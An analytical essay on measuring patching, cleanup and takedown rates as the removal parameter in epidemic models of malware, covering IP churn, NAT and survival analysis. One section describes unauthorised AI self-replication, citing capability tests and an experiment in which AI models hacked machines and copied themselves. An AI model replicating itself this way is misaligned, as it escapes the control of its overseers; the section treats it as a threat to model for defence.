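# Measured patching, cleanup and takedown rates as the removal parameter for malware spread

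## What a removal rate is and what it does in a spreading model

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, and some malware spreads without human help. A worm, the best-known kind, searches a network for machines with a particular flaw, breaks into them and uses each one to look for more. Researchers describe this spread with equations borrowed from the study of infectious disease. The two main parameters are the infection rate, β, which is how fast an infected machine infects others, and the removal rate, γ, which is the chance per unit of time that an infected machine stops being infected.

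Modellers have often chosen γ to fit the curve they wanted to reproduce. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) modelled the Code Red worm, which hit Windows web servers in July 2001. They set γ to 0.05 per unit of model time, choosing it and the other parameters so that the output would match the observed number of infected machines. They added that predicting a future worm would require a way to determine such values beforehand.

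The choice matters because removal helps determine whether malware spreads at all. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an analysis of virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents. This was partly because many known viruses were below the epidemic threshold, the point at which new infections only just replace those that end.

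### The equation and its threshold

Take a population of N machines, of which S are susceptible (they have the flaw and no infection) and I are infected. The standard model goes back to work that Kermack and McKendrick began publishing in the 1920s. In the notation of Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, the number of infected machines changes as follows:

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI

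The daily change in infected machines equals new infections minus removals. Each infected machine makes β contacts a day that could pass on the infection, but only the share S/N of those contacts reaches susceptible machines. The rest reach machines that are immune or already infected. Each day, a fraction of the infected machines, set by γ, is removed.

With a constant γ, an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. A machine that makes β effective contacts a day for 1/γ days makes β/γ of them in all, and at the start of an outbreak, when nearly every machine is susceptible, nearly every such contact produces a new infection. Hence the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes before its removal:

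R = β/γ

The equation also shows that the number of infected machines increases when βS/N exceeds γ, or equivalently when (β/γ) × (S/N) exceeds 1. At exactly 1, new infections equal removals. Epidemiologists reserve the symbol R₀ for the value of this product in a fully susceptible population. The product falls as the susceptible share falls. If R₀ is 3, infections start to decline once fewer than a third of the machines are still susceptible.

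What becomes of a machine after removal depends on the model. In an SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed) it becomes immune. In an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) it becomes susceptible again. The equation above holds for both, so the threshold at the start of an outbreak is the same, though the later course can differ a great deal where reinfection is common. (The R in "SIR" labels the class of removed machines and has nothing to do with the reproduction number.)

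The exact value of γ matters most when the malware is close to the threshold. If β is 0.06 per day, a removal rate of 0.05 gives R = 1.2 and a slowly growing outbreak, while a rate of 0.07 gives R = 0.86 and an outbreak that dies out. If β is 1 per day, the same removal rates give R = 20 and R = 14, and early growth is almost identical because removal is too slow in either case to limit it. Zou and colleagues' fitted values for Code Red give an initial R of 16. For such a worm, an error of a third in γ would hardly change the first hours, though it would change how long the infection lingered.

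Between those extremes, the removal rate strongly affects the size of the outbreak. Hethcote gives a formula for the largest share of an SIR population infected at any one time. With R = 3 and almost everyone susceptible at the start, the peak is 30%. Doubling the removal rate lowers R to 1.5 and the peak to about 6%.

All this assumes that any machine can reach any other. If each machine can reach only certain neighbours, the threshold also depends on the shape of the network. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié proved that an outbreak with few initial infections stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a number that rises as machines become more densely connected. The removal rate still matters, but β/γ must now be below the reciprocal of the spectral radius.

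### Rate, mean lifetime and half-life

Few measurements are reported as γ. A security company may report a median time to removal, while a model with monthly steps may need the fraction removed each month. If the removal rate is constant, a share e^(−γt) of the original infections remains after t days. The mean lifetime is 1/γ, and the half-life, the time it takes for half the infections to be removed, is 0.693/γ.

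If 1,000 machines are infected, there are no new infections, and 5% of those still infected are removed each day, 950 remain after one day and about 903 after two. The removal rate is γ = −ln(0.95), or 0.0513 per day. The half-life is 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5 days, so about 500 machines remain after two weeks and about 250 after four. The mean lifetime is 19.5 days.

The mean lifetime exceeds the half-life because some machines remain long after half have been removed, which raises the average. Someone who mistakes a half-life of 13.5 days for a mean lifetime will compute γ as 0.074, which is 44% too high, and will underestimate R by 31%.

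A rate also differs from the fraction lost over an interval. For a loss of 5% a day, the two are nearly equal (a daily rate of 0.0513 against a fraction of 0.05), but the difference grows over longer intervals because each day's loss comes out of a smaller remainder. A population of machines shrinking by 5% a day loses 30% in a week and 79% in thirty days, whereas multiplying the daily loss by the number of days would give 35% and an impossible 150%.

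These conversions hold only if γ is constant, meaning that a machine infected for a year is as likely to be clean tomorrow as one infected this morning. The removal rate at a given infection age is called the hazard. When removal times vary widely, the hazard usually changes with age, and the half-life then no longer determines the mean time to removal.

### Four processes that share one name

"Removal" in a model can refer to very different events. Draief and colleagues use one term for the patching of a computer, its disconnection by a quarantine system, and the end of its infectious period, for instance because the worm has tried all its neighbours. Combining these events is harmless in a proof about thresholds, but it causes problems when someone needs a numerical rate, because the data come from separate processes that act on different parts of the model. The relevant processes here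 are patching, cleanup, takedown and retirement.

**Patching** fixes the flaw, so an uninfected machine that had it moves directly from susceptible to immune. The equation above does not include this transition. Patching these machines leaves fewer targets and so lowers the current reproduction number, but it does not end existing infections any sooner. If administrators patch half of all susceptible machines overnight, S/N halves and γ does not change.

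A patching curve (the share of vulnerable machines fixed after a given number of days) does not automatically give a value of γ. Zou and colleagues used separate terms in their model for hosts removed while infectious and hosts removed while still susceptible. Draief and colleagues left out the patching of uninfected machines, which they said is defensible when patching is much slower than the spread of the worm.

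The effect of patching an already infected machine is harder to model. Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, assumed that a patch ends the infection and confers immunity in one step. They gave it a "patching rate" p, separate from a "death rate" d at which infections disappear without a patch. In their equation p therefore appears twice, because patching removes infected machines and steadily shrinks the vulnerable population. The assumption is reasonable for Code Red, because a reboot was enough to clear the worm from a machine. Other malware survives the patch, so the machine stays infected until somebody cleans it, and the patch only makes it immune afterwards instead of susceptible again.

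**Cleanup** removes the malware from an infected machine, and is the process that γ most naturally describes. The machine moves from infected to immune if the flaw has been closed, and back to susceptible if it has not. For example, a Code Red server that was rebooted but not patched could catch the worm again.

The Conficker worm shows that cleanup can lag far behind patching. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw shortly before the worm appeared in November 2008, and within months defenders had taken over the internet domains from which infected machines fetched instructions. Yet six years later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) still found nearly a million infected machines, as they report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. Conficker also disabled Windows updates and popular anti-virus products on the machines it infected, which is good reason to doubt that those machines follow the same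 patching curve as healthy ones.

**Takedown** means that a hosting company, domain registrar or other provider switches off a malicious site, server or account. Its role in the model depends on what counts as an infected unit. If the unit is a website or a rented server, takedown ends the infection and is part of γ. If the provider switches off a server that only sends orders to infected machines, those machines remain infected. Their owners gain some protection from the original attackers, but Asghari and colleagues point out that the machines are still vulnerable and somebody else can compromise them. In a model of infected computers, such a takedown may reduce β if spreading depended on the orders, but it does not change γ.

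**Retirement** occurs when a device leaves the population because it breaks or because somebody unplugs or replaces it. It corresponds to death in a disease model, and Hethcote's general diagram has a death arrow out of every class, healthy or infected. Only the arrow out of the infected class contributes to γ. Models of fast outbreaks leave out births and deaths because few people die of other causes within a few weeks. Leaving them out is not safe for an infection that lasts years. Asghari and colleagues found, for example, that the cleanup of Conficker seemed even slower than the replacement of machines running Windows XP. Replacement also brings in new devices, which refill the susceptible pool if they have the old flaw.

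When several of these processes act independently and at constant rates on the same infected machines, γ is the sum of their rates. For example, Chen and colleagues' equation removes a fraction d + p of infected machines at every step, where d is the fraction whose infections end without a patch and p is the fraction that are patched. Their simulation of Code Red set d at ten times p, so nearly all the assumed removal happened without a patch.

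Infected machines can go silent for several reasons. During Code Red's main day of spreading, more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines went silent before the worm's programmed stop at midnight. Administrators had patched some, rebooted others and filtered the traffic of others, but the count of silent machines does not separate these cases. Silence also does not prove removal. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, ran the WannaCry worm on 51 virtual machines and saw irregular gaps between one machine's attacks, so they added a dormant state from which a machine can become active again. This left the formula for R₀ unchanged, but counting every dormant machine as removed would give the wrong value for γ.

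### AI replicators and their loss term

An AI replicator is an AI system that can set up further running copies of itself on other machines or accounts without authorisation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete working replica, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the application code and the environment in which it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests break this ability into components, which include obtaining the weights, deploying on new computers and acquiring money or computing power. Experiments have since combined such steps. In one, reported by Min (2026) in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, AI models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack further machines.

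A population of replicators grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which counts active AI systems instead of machines, lists the ways a population loses members: they run out of computing budget, lose access to resources, or are detected or shut down. A model without a loss term would predict growth from any copying success rate above zero, even for a replicator that defenders remove faster than it copies itself.

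Crawley and Tanaka express losses as a fraction μ of the population per interval τ, where τ is the average length of one attempt to add members. A constant removal rate γ converts to μ = 1 − e^(−γτ). The 5%-a-day example gives μ = 0.05 if an attempt takes a day and μ = 0.30 if it takes a week, so a loss fraction can't be interpreted without its interval.

The symbols themselves are a trap for anyone who copies a value from one model into another.

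| Model | Loss of infected or active units | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Hethcote | γ, a rate | β is per infected individual |
| Zou and colleagues | γ, a rate | β is per pair of machines, so R = βN/γ at the start; μ governs the immunisation of uninfected machines |
| Chen and colleagues | d + p, per time step | p also shrinks the pool of targets |
| Chernikova and colleagues | μ, a rate | γ₁ and γ₂ are moves into and out of dormancy |
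| Crawley and Tanaka | μ, a fraction per interval | the unit is an active AI system, not a machine |

### The order of the work

Getting from raw data to a defensible loss term takes five steps, in this order. The first is to count infected machines, because a falling number of internet addresses in a log may not mean a falling number of machines. The second is to estimate a rate from those counts or from the lifetimes of individual infections. The third is to establish which of the four processes the data recorded, and whether that process ends infections in the case at hand. The fourth is to choose the model, since the same decline implies a different γ if some of the cleaned machines were reinfected in the meantime. The fifth is to apply the rate to an AI replicator. This is worth doing only if the rate holds up through the first four steps, and it still requires an argument that whatever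 removed the old malware would also remove the new system.

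## Counting infected machines before measuring their decline

Researchers can rarely inspect infected machines directly. They usually work from a log of the internet (IP) addresses from which infected machines made contact, and an address is an unreliable stand-in for a machine. To estimate a removal rate from the log, they can either count addresses at regular intervals and measure how fast the count falls, or treat the time between each address's first and last appearance as the lifetime of an infection. An error that ruins one of these estimates can barely affect the other, so it matters which method a study used.

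### Where the logs come from

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that infected machines report to. For Conficker, defenders worked out how infected machines generated 250 new domain names every day, and logged every machine that contacted the names they had taken over. Healthy machines have little reason to contact such names, so the log contains few false entries. It misses machines behind a firewall that blocks the outgoing connection, and it stops recording any machine that the attackers redirect to other names.

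A darknet is a range of valid but unused addresses. Much of the traffic it receives comes from machines scanning the internet for victims. A darknet therefore records only malware that scans, and a small range catches few of the scans. A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable device and logs whoever attacks it. It misses attackers that never reach it or that look for a flaw it does not imitate.

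Abuse feeds are lists of infected addresses that an organisation compiles from such sources and sends to network operators. They omit infections that their sources miss, and an address can stay on a list after the infected machine has moved to another address. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020) found that about 53% of the blocklists it studied, which operators use to refuse traffic, held at least one address that its provider reassigns between customers. Reused addresses could leave innocent users blocked for as long as 44 days. Counting such listings as live infections would lead to an underestimate of the removal rate.

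### One machine under many addresses

Many internet providers periodically change their customers' IP addresses, which is called IP churn. The best evidence of its scale comes from Torpig, a botnet (a network of infected machines under common control). In January 2009, a research team took control of Torpig for ten days by registering the domain names its machines were about to contact. Each machine sent an identifier computed from its hard disk, so the team could compare the number of machines with the number of IP addresses.

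The log recorded 1,247,642 addresses but only 182,800 machines, or nearly seven addresses per machine. One machine used 694 addresses. Germany had 13.4 addresses per machine, the United States 2.9 and the Netherlands 1.75. Counting addresses made Germany appear to have twice as many infections as the United States, when it had fewer than half as many.

The error from counting addresses instead of machines grows with the counting window. Torpig machines called in every 20 minutes, which is more often than most addresses change. Over an hour, there were only about 1% more addresses than identifiers, but over a day the difference was 36.5%. *Conficker and Beyond* (Shin and Gu, 2010) counted 24.9 million Conficker addresses over eight days and called them victims. It acknowledged that the number was inexact but described the usual gap between addresses and machines as slight. If those machines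 changed address as often as Torpig's did, there were about 4 million of them.

Address churn can greatly inflate removal rates estimated from infection lifetimes. Suppose infections last 100 days on average, so the removal rate γ is 0.01 per day. If addresses change every 24 hours, an average infection looks like a hundred one-day infections, and the estimated γ is near 1 per day, a hundred times too high. If addresses change at random and last 100 days on average, the estimate is 0.02 per day, twice the true value. In general, when both rates are constant, the apparent removal rate is the true rate plus the rate at which addresses change.

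Estimates based on falling counts can still be valid despite churn if every count uses the same window and churn stays constant. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023) show how the window affects the count in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*. Their example is Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices, as observed in 38 networks in February 2018.

| Method | One day (average) | One week (average) | 28 days |
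|---|---|---|---|
| Unique addresses | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Most addresses active at once, summed over networks | 1,837 | 2,187 | 2,673 |
| Estimate corrected for churn | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |

For the same botnet in the same month, the daily address count is 91% lower than the 28-day count. Comparing the 28-day count from one report with the daily count from a later one would therefore make it look as if 91% of the infections had gone. Even a perfect count of machines would be higher over a longer window, because new infections keep replacing old ones.

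The corrected estimate in the last row accounts for machines that change addresses. If addresses last d days, a machine that stays online throughout a window of T days appears under 1 + T/d addresses on average. In a one-week window, that is eight addresses per machine if addresses change daily and 1.07 if they last 100 days. To estimate the number of machines, Böck and colleagues multiply each network's address count by its average d/(d + T), calculated from measured address durations. The durations come from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of small measuring devices with permanent identifiers.

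The same devices provided a test, since their true number is known. Plain address counts overstated that number by a factor of 1.14 over a day, 2.06 over a week and 5.12 over 28 days, while the corrected estimates were between 2% and 9% too low. However, the method assumes that each machine is present for the whole window. Seven addresses seen for a day each could belong to one machine infected all week or to seven machines infected for one day each. The formula gives about one machine in both cases, so short-lived infections need to be counted over short windows.

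Churn also remains very uneven. In *Ebb and Flow*, Baltra, Song and Heidemann followed 12,855 Atlas devices in the last quarter of 2020 and found that 34% changed their address at least once. No single correction factor will suit every network, and one that suits a network now may not suit it a few years later. *Supplemental data for "DynamIPs"*, from the internet measurement group CAIDA, covers six large networks from 2015 to 2019. Connections that also had an address under IPv6, the newer address system, tended to keep their IPv4 address for longer. As a provider introduces IPv6, its weekly count of infected IPv4 addresses may therefore fall without any cleanup, which would make the removal rate look too high.

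### Many machines behind one address

Network address translation (NAT) allows several devices to share one public address. A home router does this for one household, and carrier-grade NAT does it for many. Nearly 79% of Torpig-infected machines were behind NAT or a similar system, such as a proxy or firewall. In one group that the team could examine, 9,336 machines shared 2,753 addresses.

When infected machines share an address, infections appear to last longer than they do, because the address stays in the log until the last infected machine behind it is clean. Suppose ten infected machines share each address, and all have the same constant removal rate. When half the machines are clean, only about one address in a thousand has left the log. The average address stays in the log 2.9 times as long as the average infection lasts, so an analyst who used address lifetimes would set γ at about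 a third of its true value. The address count falls at the correct rate only later, when few addresses have more than one infected machine left.

Growth in sharing has the opposite effect, because moving infected customers from separate addresses to shared ones lowers the count and makes γ look too high. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) reports that carrier-grade NAT has become more common as IPv4 addresses have run out, and that one address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. In measurements at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, reliance on it was heaviest in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. Differences in measured removal rates between countries can therefore reflect how providers allocate addresses.

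Carrier-grade NAT can also make one machine appear under several addresses. Böck and colleagues found Mirai machines that changed address unusually often because their provider rotated them through a shared pool. They deleted the affected ranges, which reduced their data from 40,609 addresses to 37,389. They know of no general way to count the machines behind a shared address unless the malware sends identifiers. But the identifiers in Hajime, another botnet of household devices, often change when the device reboots.

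### Silence that looks like cleanup

A machine that stops appearing in a log may still be infected. A sinkhole that goes offline for a day records no infections that day. Attackers can also regain control of their machines, as Torpig's operators did on 4 February 2009, when they distributed an update that changed the domain names the machines contacted. The research team lost contact with the botnet, although no one had cleaned the machines.

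Some defences also hide infections. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) followed Mirai infections among the customers of a medium-sized European internet provider, which quarantined some of those customers. A quarantined device cannot reach a darknet or honeypot, so it disappears from the data whether or not its owner has removed the malware. The researchers therefore had to record separately how long each customer spent in quarantine. In all these cases, removal looks faster than it is.

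Coverage also differed widely between sources in the Mirai study. A darknet of about 300,000 addresses recorded around 150 infected addresses a day in the provider's consumer network. A honeypot spread over 738 addresses and the daily feed from Shadowserver, a non-profit that reports infections to network operators, each recorded about a tenth as many. The study therefore relied mainly on the darknet to time removals.

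Suppose a feed records a random tenth of infected machines each day. A machine that stays infected has a 48% chance of going unrecorded for a whole week, so a study that treated a week without a record as removal would wrongly count almost half of the still-infected machines as clean. Sparse coverage also creates the opposite bias. An infection that lasts two days has an 81% chance of never being recorded, against 4% for one that lasts thirty days, so long infections are overrepresented in the feed. Which bias is larger depends on the infections' true lifetimes, so a sparse feed is a poor basis for measuring them.

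To guard against false removals, Çetin and colleagues assessed each customer after 14 days and then watched for another 21. Thirty-four customers, or 15%, appeared again in that second period, and the researchers reclassified them as still infected at day 14. Some may have been clean and then caught Mirai again, in which case the correction makes removal look too slow. The provider's records linked every address to a customer, which solved the churn problem.

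Combining feeds improves coverage, but the overlap between them is a poor measure of how much they miss. About 55% of the provider's addresses in the honeypot log were also in the Shadowserver feed, but that feed draws partly on honeypots, so the two are not independent samples. Churn also distorts overlap. When Asghari and colleagues compared the sinkhole logs for Conficker and GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses collected over six weeks also appeared in the Conficker log, but the overlap fell to 6% when the logs were matched day by day.

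### How the Conficker study made its count

Asghari and colleagues faced most of these problems in one dataset, a sinkhole log that ran from February 2009 to September 2014. It contained 223 million unique addresses for 2009 and 120 million for 2013. Nearly one million machines were still infected soon afterwards. No plausible speed of cleanup can explain the difference between that number and 120 million, so most of it must come from address churn. German addresses typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer there could add hundreds of addresses to a yearly total, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same address for months.

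The study counted the unique addresses in each hour and took the average, without trying to estimate the number of machines behind them. Few machines change address within an hour, so this removes nearly all the churn. But most Conficker machines contacted the sinkhole only about once a day, so an hourly count includes just a fraction of them and is a poor measure of the botnet's size.

It can still give the rate of decline. If the count is C, the number of infected machines is I and the visible share is k, then C = kI. A constant k halves or quarters every count alike and leaves the percentage fall from one year to the next unchanged. If k itself changes, the change goes straight into the estimate:

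apparent rate of decline = true rate of decline − growth rate of k

For example, suppose the number of infected machines declines at a true rate of 0.40 per year, a loss of 33% a year, while the visible share falls from 30% to 20% over three years. The visible share shrinks at a rate of 0.135 per year, so the apparent rate of decline is 0.535 per year, a third too high. The same drift would barely affect an estimate for malware that disappears at 5% a day. The error matters most when removal is slow and measured over several years, as with Conficker.

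Sinkhole downtime was easier to handle because it was temporary. Most interruptions lasted a few hours, though one lasted several weeks. Asghari and colleagues compared each weekly value in the worldwide count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of values furthest from it. They reasoned that infections do not vanish suddenly and then return to their previous level. The method works for short gaps, but if an interruption fills more than half of the two-month window, the median falls too and the low values no longer stand out.

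The study excluded India and Malaysia because this filter could not fix the problems with their counts. India's ratio of subscribers to available addresses indicated widespread NAT by internet providers, and the study had no clear way to correct for it. Malaysia's count dropped and fluctuated for months at a time, probably because of national filtering. The study kept China, where the count fell abruptly near the end of 2010, and found signs that a surge in IPv6 use had caused the drop, since the sinkhole could not record IPv6 addresses directly. Counting that drop as cleanup would have raised China's removal rate considerably.

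The remaining weakness is gradual drift in the hourly count. Asghari and colleagues treated downtime, missing logs and firewalls as noise with no systematic direction, which is reasonable for random interruptions. But while Conficker was declining, providers were running out of IPv4 addresses and turning to carrier-grade NAT. Where infected customers moved behind shared addresses, the hourly count fell and cleanup looked faster than it was. Excluding India removed the clearest case, but the hourly method cannot correct for the same shift in other countries.

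### Checks for a published count

A reader who has only the published figures can still test them:

1. Find out what the study counted. Customer records are better than addresses, and so are malware identifiers if they survive a reboot.
2. Make sure that every point in the series uses the same window. If the study gives both daily and weekly totals, compare them. A weekly total several times the daily one means heavy churn, rapid turnover of infections or both.
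3. For estimates based on lifetimes, compare the median lifetime with the usual life of an address in the same networks. If both are close to 24 hours, the study has probably measured address changes.
4. Look at sudden drops. Owners clean their machines at different times, so a large fall within a week, especially in one country or provider, suggests an outage, a filter or a change in addressing. If the count later recovers to its old level, the machines were there all along.
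5. Check how many days of silence the study accepted as removal, and how often the source records a machine that is known to be infected. With a daily chance of 10%, it takes 29 days of silence to bring the risk of missing a live infection below 5%.
6. For a series that covers several years, work out how far visibility would have to fall to produce the whole decline. A 50% drop in the count needs no cleanup at all if the visible share went from 30% to 15%. If the study offers no evidence that visibility was stable, recalculate γ with a plausible drift in each direction and use the resulting range.

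## Turning counts and lifetimes into a removal rate

Once researchers have a reliable count, they can estimate the removal rate γ from how long individual infections last or from how quickly the total number of infections falls. Lifetimes measure removal directly. Using the total requires only a consistent count, but the decline understates removal because new infections replace some of those removed.

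### Following individual machines

Some machines will still be infected when a study ends, and others will drop out of view earlier. Statisticians call these infection lifetimes censored, because they know only that the infection lasted at least until the last observation. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial or leave it, also works for infected machines.

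Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe such data with two functions. The survival function S(t) is the probability of getting past time t without the event, which here means the share of infections that last longer than t days. The hazard h(t) is the removal rate at infection age t. Each determines the other:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve up to time t. If the hazard is a constant γ, then H(t) = γt and the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−γt). Plotting −ln S(t) against time tests whether the removal rate is constant. If it is, the plot is a straight line with slope γ. If the curve flattens, older infections are harder to remove.

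For a constant removal rate γ, the correct estimate is the number of removals divided by the total time that machines spent infected and under observation, including the censored cases. Tenable's *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability?*, a security company's analysis, excludes vulnerabilities that were never fixed because they "can skew the overall results", but excluding them skews the results far more. Suppose γ is 0.01 per day and a study follows 100 infected machines for 60 days. About 45 infections end in that time, and dividing 45 by the total of about 4,500 machine-days gives the correct rate of 0.01 per day. Those 45 infections last 27 days on average, so an analyst who averaged only the completed lifetimes would put γ at 0.037, nearly four times too high.

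The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve without assuming a constant removal rate. At each time when removals occur, it multiplies the curve's previous value by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of machines infected and in view just before that time and d is the number removed. A machine that drops out of view counts in n until then.

In an invented example, a study starts with 100 infected hosts and checks them weekly:

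| Week | Infected and in view at the start | Cleaned | Lost from view | Share not cleaned that week | Still infected at the end (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 48% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 43% |

The correct surviving share is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43%. Only 27 hosts are still visibly infected, so an analyst who counted the lost hosts as cleaned would report 27%. The average removal rate over the three weeks would then be 0.44 per week, 56% higher than the correct rate of 0.28.

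The calculation treats lost hosts as present for the whole week in which they vanished. If they all vanished at the start of that week, the estimate would be 38%, so daily records are better than weekly ones. The hazard falls from 0.51 per week in week 1 to 0.22 in week 2 and 0.11 in week 3, but the last value is based on three removals among 30 hosts, so the true share cleaned in week 3 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Survival curves are often this uncertain at the right-hand end, where the slowest removals are.

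A curve that never falls to one half has no median. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which measured how long exceptions persist in the rules of security software, had such a curve and reported a restricted mean instead. This is the average lifetime with each case capped at a fixed period, which was three years in that study. It fairly summarizes the period observed, but its reciprocal is not γ. In the 60-day study above, the restricted mean is 45 days and its reciprocal is 0.022 per day, more than twice the true rate.

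### Survival curves from real machines

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to patching on 8.4 million Windows computers that sent data to the antivirus company Symantec. "Survival" here meant staying unpatched, so the curves describe the susceptible pool and not γ. Computers left the data when their owners removed the antivirus product, stopped sharing data or upgraded the operating system, and the study treated each computer's last report as the moment of censoring. It also cut a curve short if nearly all the remaining computers dropped out at about the same time, because such a sudden loss produces false spikes in the hazard.

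For the Chrome browser, the median time to patch half the vulnerable computers was 15 days, and the median time to patch 90% was 246 days. At a constant rate with a half-life of 15 days, 90% would be patched in 50 days. The patching rate among the remaining vulnerable computers must therefore have fallen steeply, and a single rate computed from the half-life would be much too high for the later months.

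The mean and median lifetime can match a constant removal rate even when the hazard is falling. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) followed infections among 760 customers of a Dutch internet provider, 228 of whom had QSnatch, malware that infects network storage devices and survives a reboot. QSnatch infections lasted 108 days on average, with a median of 76, close to the 75 that a constant rate would give. But a quarter of them lasted three days or less, whereas at a constant rate the shortest quarter would have lasted up to 31 days. About 30% were still present after 180 days, compared with the 19% expected at a constant rate. Anyone using a published mean and median should look for the whole curve first.

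Kaplan–Meier estimates also depend on why machines drop out. Clark and colleagues explain that censoring must be uninformative, meaning that those who leave at any given time must be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. Data from machines can easily violate this assumption. An owner who replaces the operating system may also remove an infection, while malware that disables the reporting software may be especially hard to remove.

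Such selection could have a large effect in *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that lets people test their home networks. Of 67 users who retested at least a day after a malware warning, 59 (88%) were clean. People who had dealt with the problem may well have been keener to check, so the figure need not apply to those who never returned. For vulnerabilities, the study also counted a device as fixed if it was no longer visible from the internet, which could mean only that somebody had switched it off.

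An analyst can calculate the extremes for the missing machines, although no formula can recover what happened to them. In the invented example, 27% of hosts remain infected if all 20 lost hosts were cleaned and stayed clean, and 47% if none were. If a conclusion holds at both ends of that range, the censoring does not affect it. When more hosts are lost, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful.

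### Fitting the decline of a total

When individual machines cannot be followed, analysts fit a curve to the total. Asghari and colleagues took this approach with Conficker. Dividing the standard equation, dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI, by I and reversing the signs gives the fractional rate of decline:

−(1/I)(dI/dt) = γ − βS/N

The left-hand side is the downward slope of ln I plotted against time. This observed rate of decline equals the removal rate γ minus the rate at which each infected machine causes new infections, so it equals γ only if spread has stopped.

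Suppose the count falls from 1,000 to 670 in 20 days, a decline of 0.02 per day. If each infected machine still causes 0.03 new infections a day, γ is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 per day. Using 0.02 as γ would understate removal by 60% and give an infection a half-life of 35 days instead of 14.

The mistake gets worse when the modeller uses this number in a spreading model. With new infections at 0.03 per day and γ wrongly set to 0.02, the reproduction number is 1.5, so the model predicts growth even though the data came from a shrinking population. The true reproduction number is 0.6. The modeller has counted the new infections twice, once in β and once by subtracting them from γ.

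If R is the current reproduction number, (β/γ) × (S/N), the correction is:

γ = observed decline / (1 − R)

The true removal rate is twice the observed decline at R = 0.5 and ten times the observed decline at R = 0.9. Near the threshold of R = 1, a small error in R causes a large error in γ, so the correction works best for malware that hardly spreads any more.

A flat total gives no estimate of γ, because it shows only that removals and new infections are in balance. The Mozi botnet, which infects routers and other household devices, is nearly such a case. In late 2023, somebody sent its machines an update that shut the malware down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) reported that about two years later there were still about 12,500 infected hosts a day, not far below the average of around 17,000 that an earlier study reported for 2022. Mozi was still spreading on its own.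 The same total of 12,500 could be maintained by 1,250 new infections a day if they lasted ten days on average, or by 125 a day if they lasted 100 days.

Adding the effect of a changing visible share k, as in the Conficker count, gives the full relation:

observed decline = γ − βS/N − growth rate of k

A slope is therefore a lower bound on γ only if visibility is stable or rising.

Following individual machines avoids most of this, since a new infection elsewhere does not lengthen the lifetime of an old one. Reinfection of the same machine is still a problem. Çetin and colleagues, for example, measured how long a customer's Mirai trouble lasted, and that period may have included several infections.

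### Snapshots, gaps between scans and late starts

Suppose ten machines become infected every day. Nine of the infections last one day and the tenth lasts 100 days, so the mean lifetime is 10.9 days. A scan on any day will find about nine short infections and 100 long ones. The mean lifetime of the infections in that snapshot is 92 days, and an analyst who used it would set γ at about an eighth of its proper value. An infection's chance of being in a snapshot is proportional to how long it lasts, so long infections are always over-represented. Even with a constant removal rate, the infections in a snapshot last twice as long on average as new ones.

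The reproduction number R is the average number of infections that each new infection goes on to cause, so estimating it requires an average across new infections. The simplest way to get one is to include only infections that begin during the study. If researchers know the age of the other infections, they can use those too, adding each machine to the Kaplan–Meier denominator only from the age at which it was first observed, because a machine first seen on day 40 of its infection provides no information about removal in the first 39 days.

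If a machine is infected at one scan and clean at the next, the infection was removed at some unknown time in between, which statisticians call interval censoring. For *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) looked for security weaknesses, such as exposed databases, at 129 maritime organisations in March 2026 and checked 123 of them again in November. Of the 79 serious weaknesses they could recheck, 42 were gone. A constant rate of 0.09 per month would produce that result, but so would 42 repairs in the first week and none afterwards. Vallet and Monnier acknowledge that a single later observation cannot show when a weakness was fixed. Some of the apparent fixes may not be real, because the scan database they used can drop an old record while the port is still open.

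The error from scanning at intervals is small if the interval is short compared with the infection lifetimes. With weekly scans, dating each removal to the first clean scan adds about three and a half days to the average lifetime. That matters little for infections that last 100 days, but it would make an estimate useless for infections that last two days. Dating removal to the last sighting instead makes lifetimes too short. Rodríguez and colleagues measured from the first daily report to the last. At least half of the Windows infections appeared on only one day, so their median lifetime was 0 days, which gives no finite removal rate.

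The start of an infection is often harder to date than its end. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked phishing sites every 30 minutes, so they could date most disappearances closely. But they started checking a site only when it appeared in an industry feed of reported addresses, so the measured site lifetimes leave out the time before the report. They consider that time minimal, based on earlier research.

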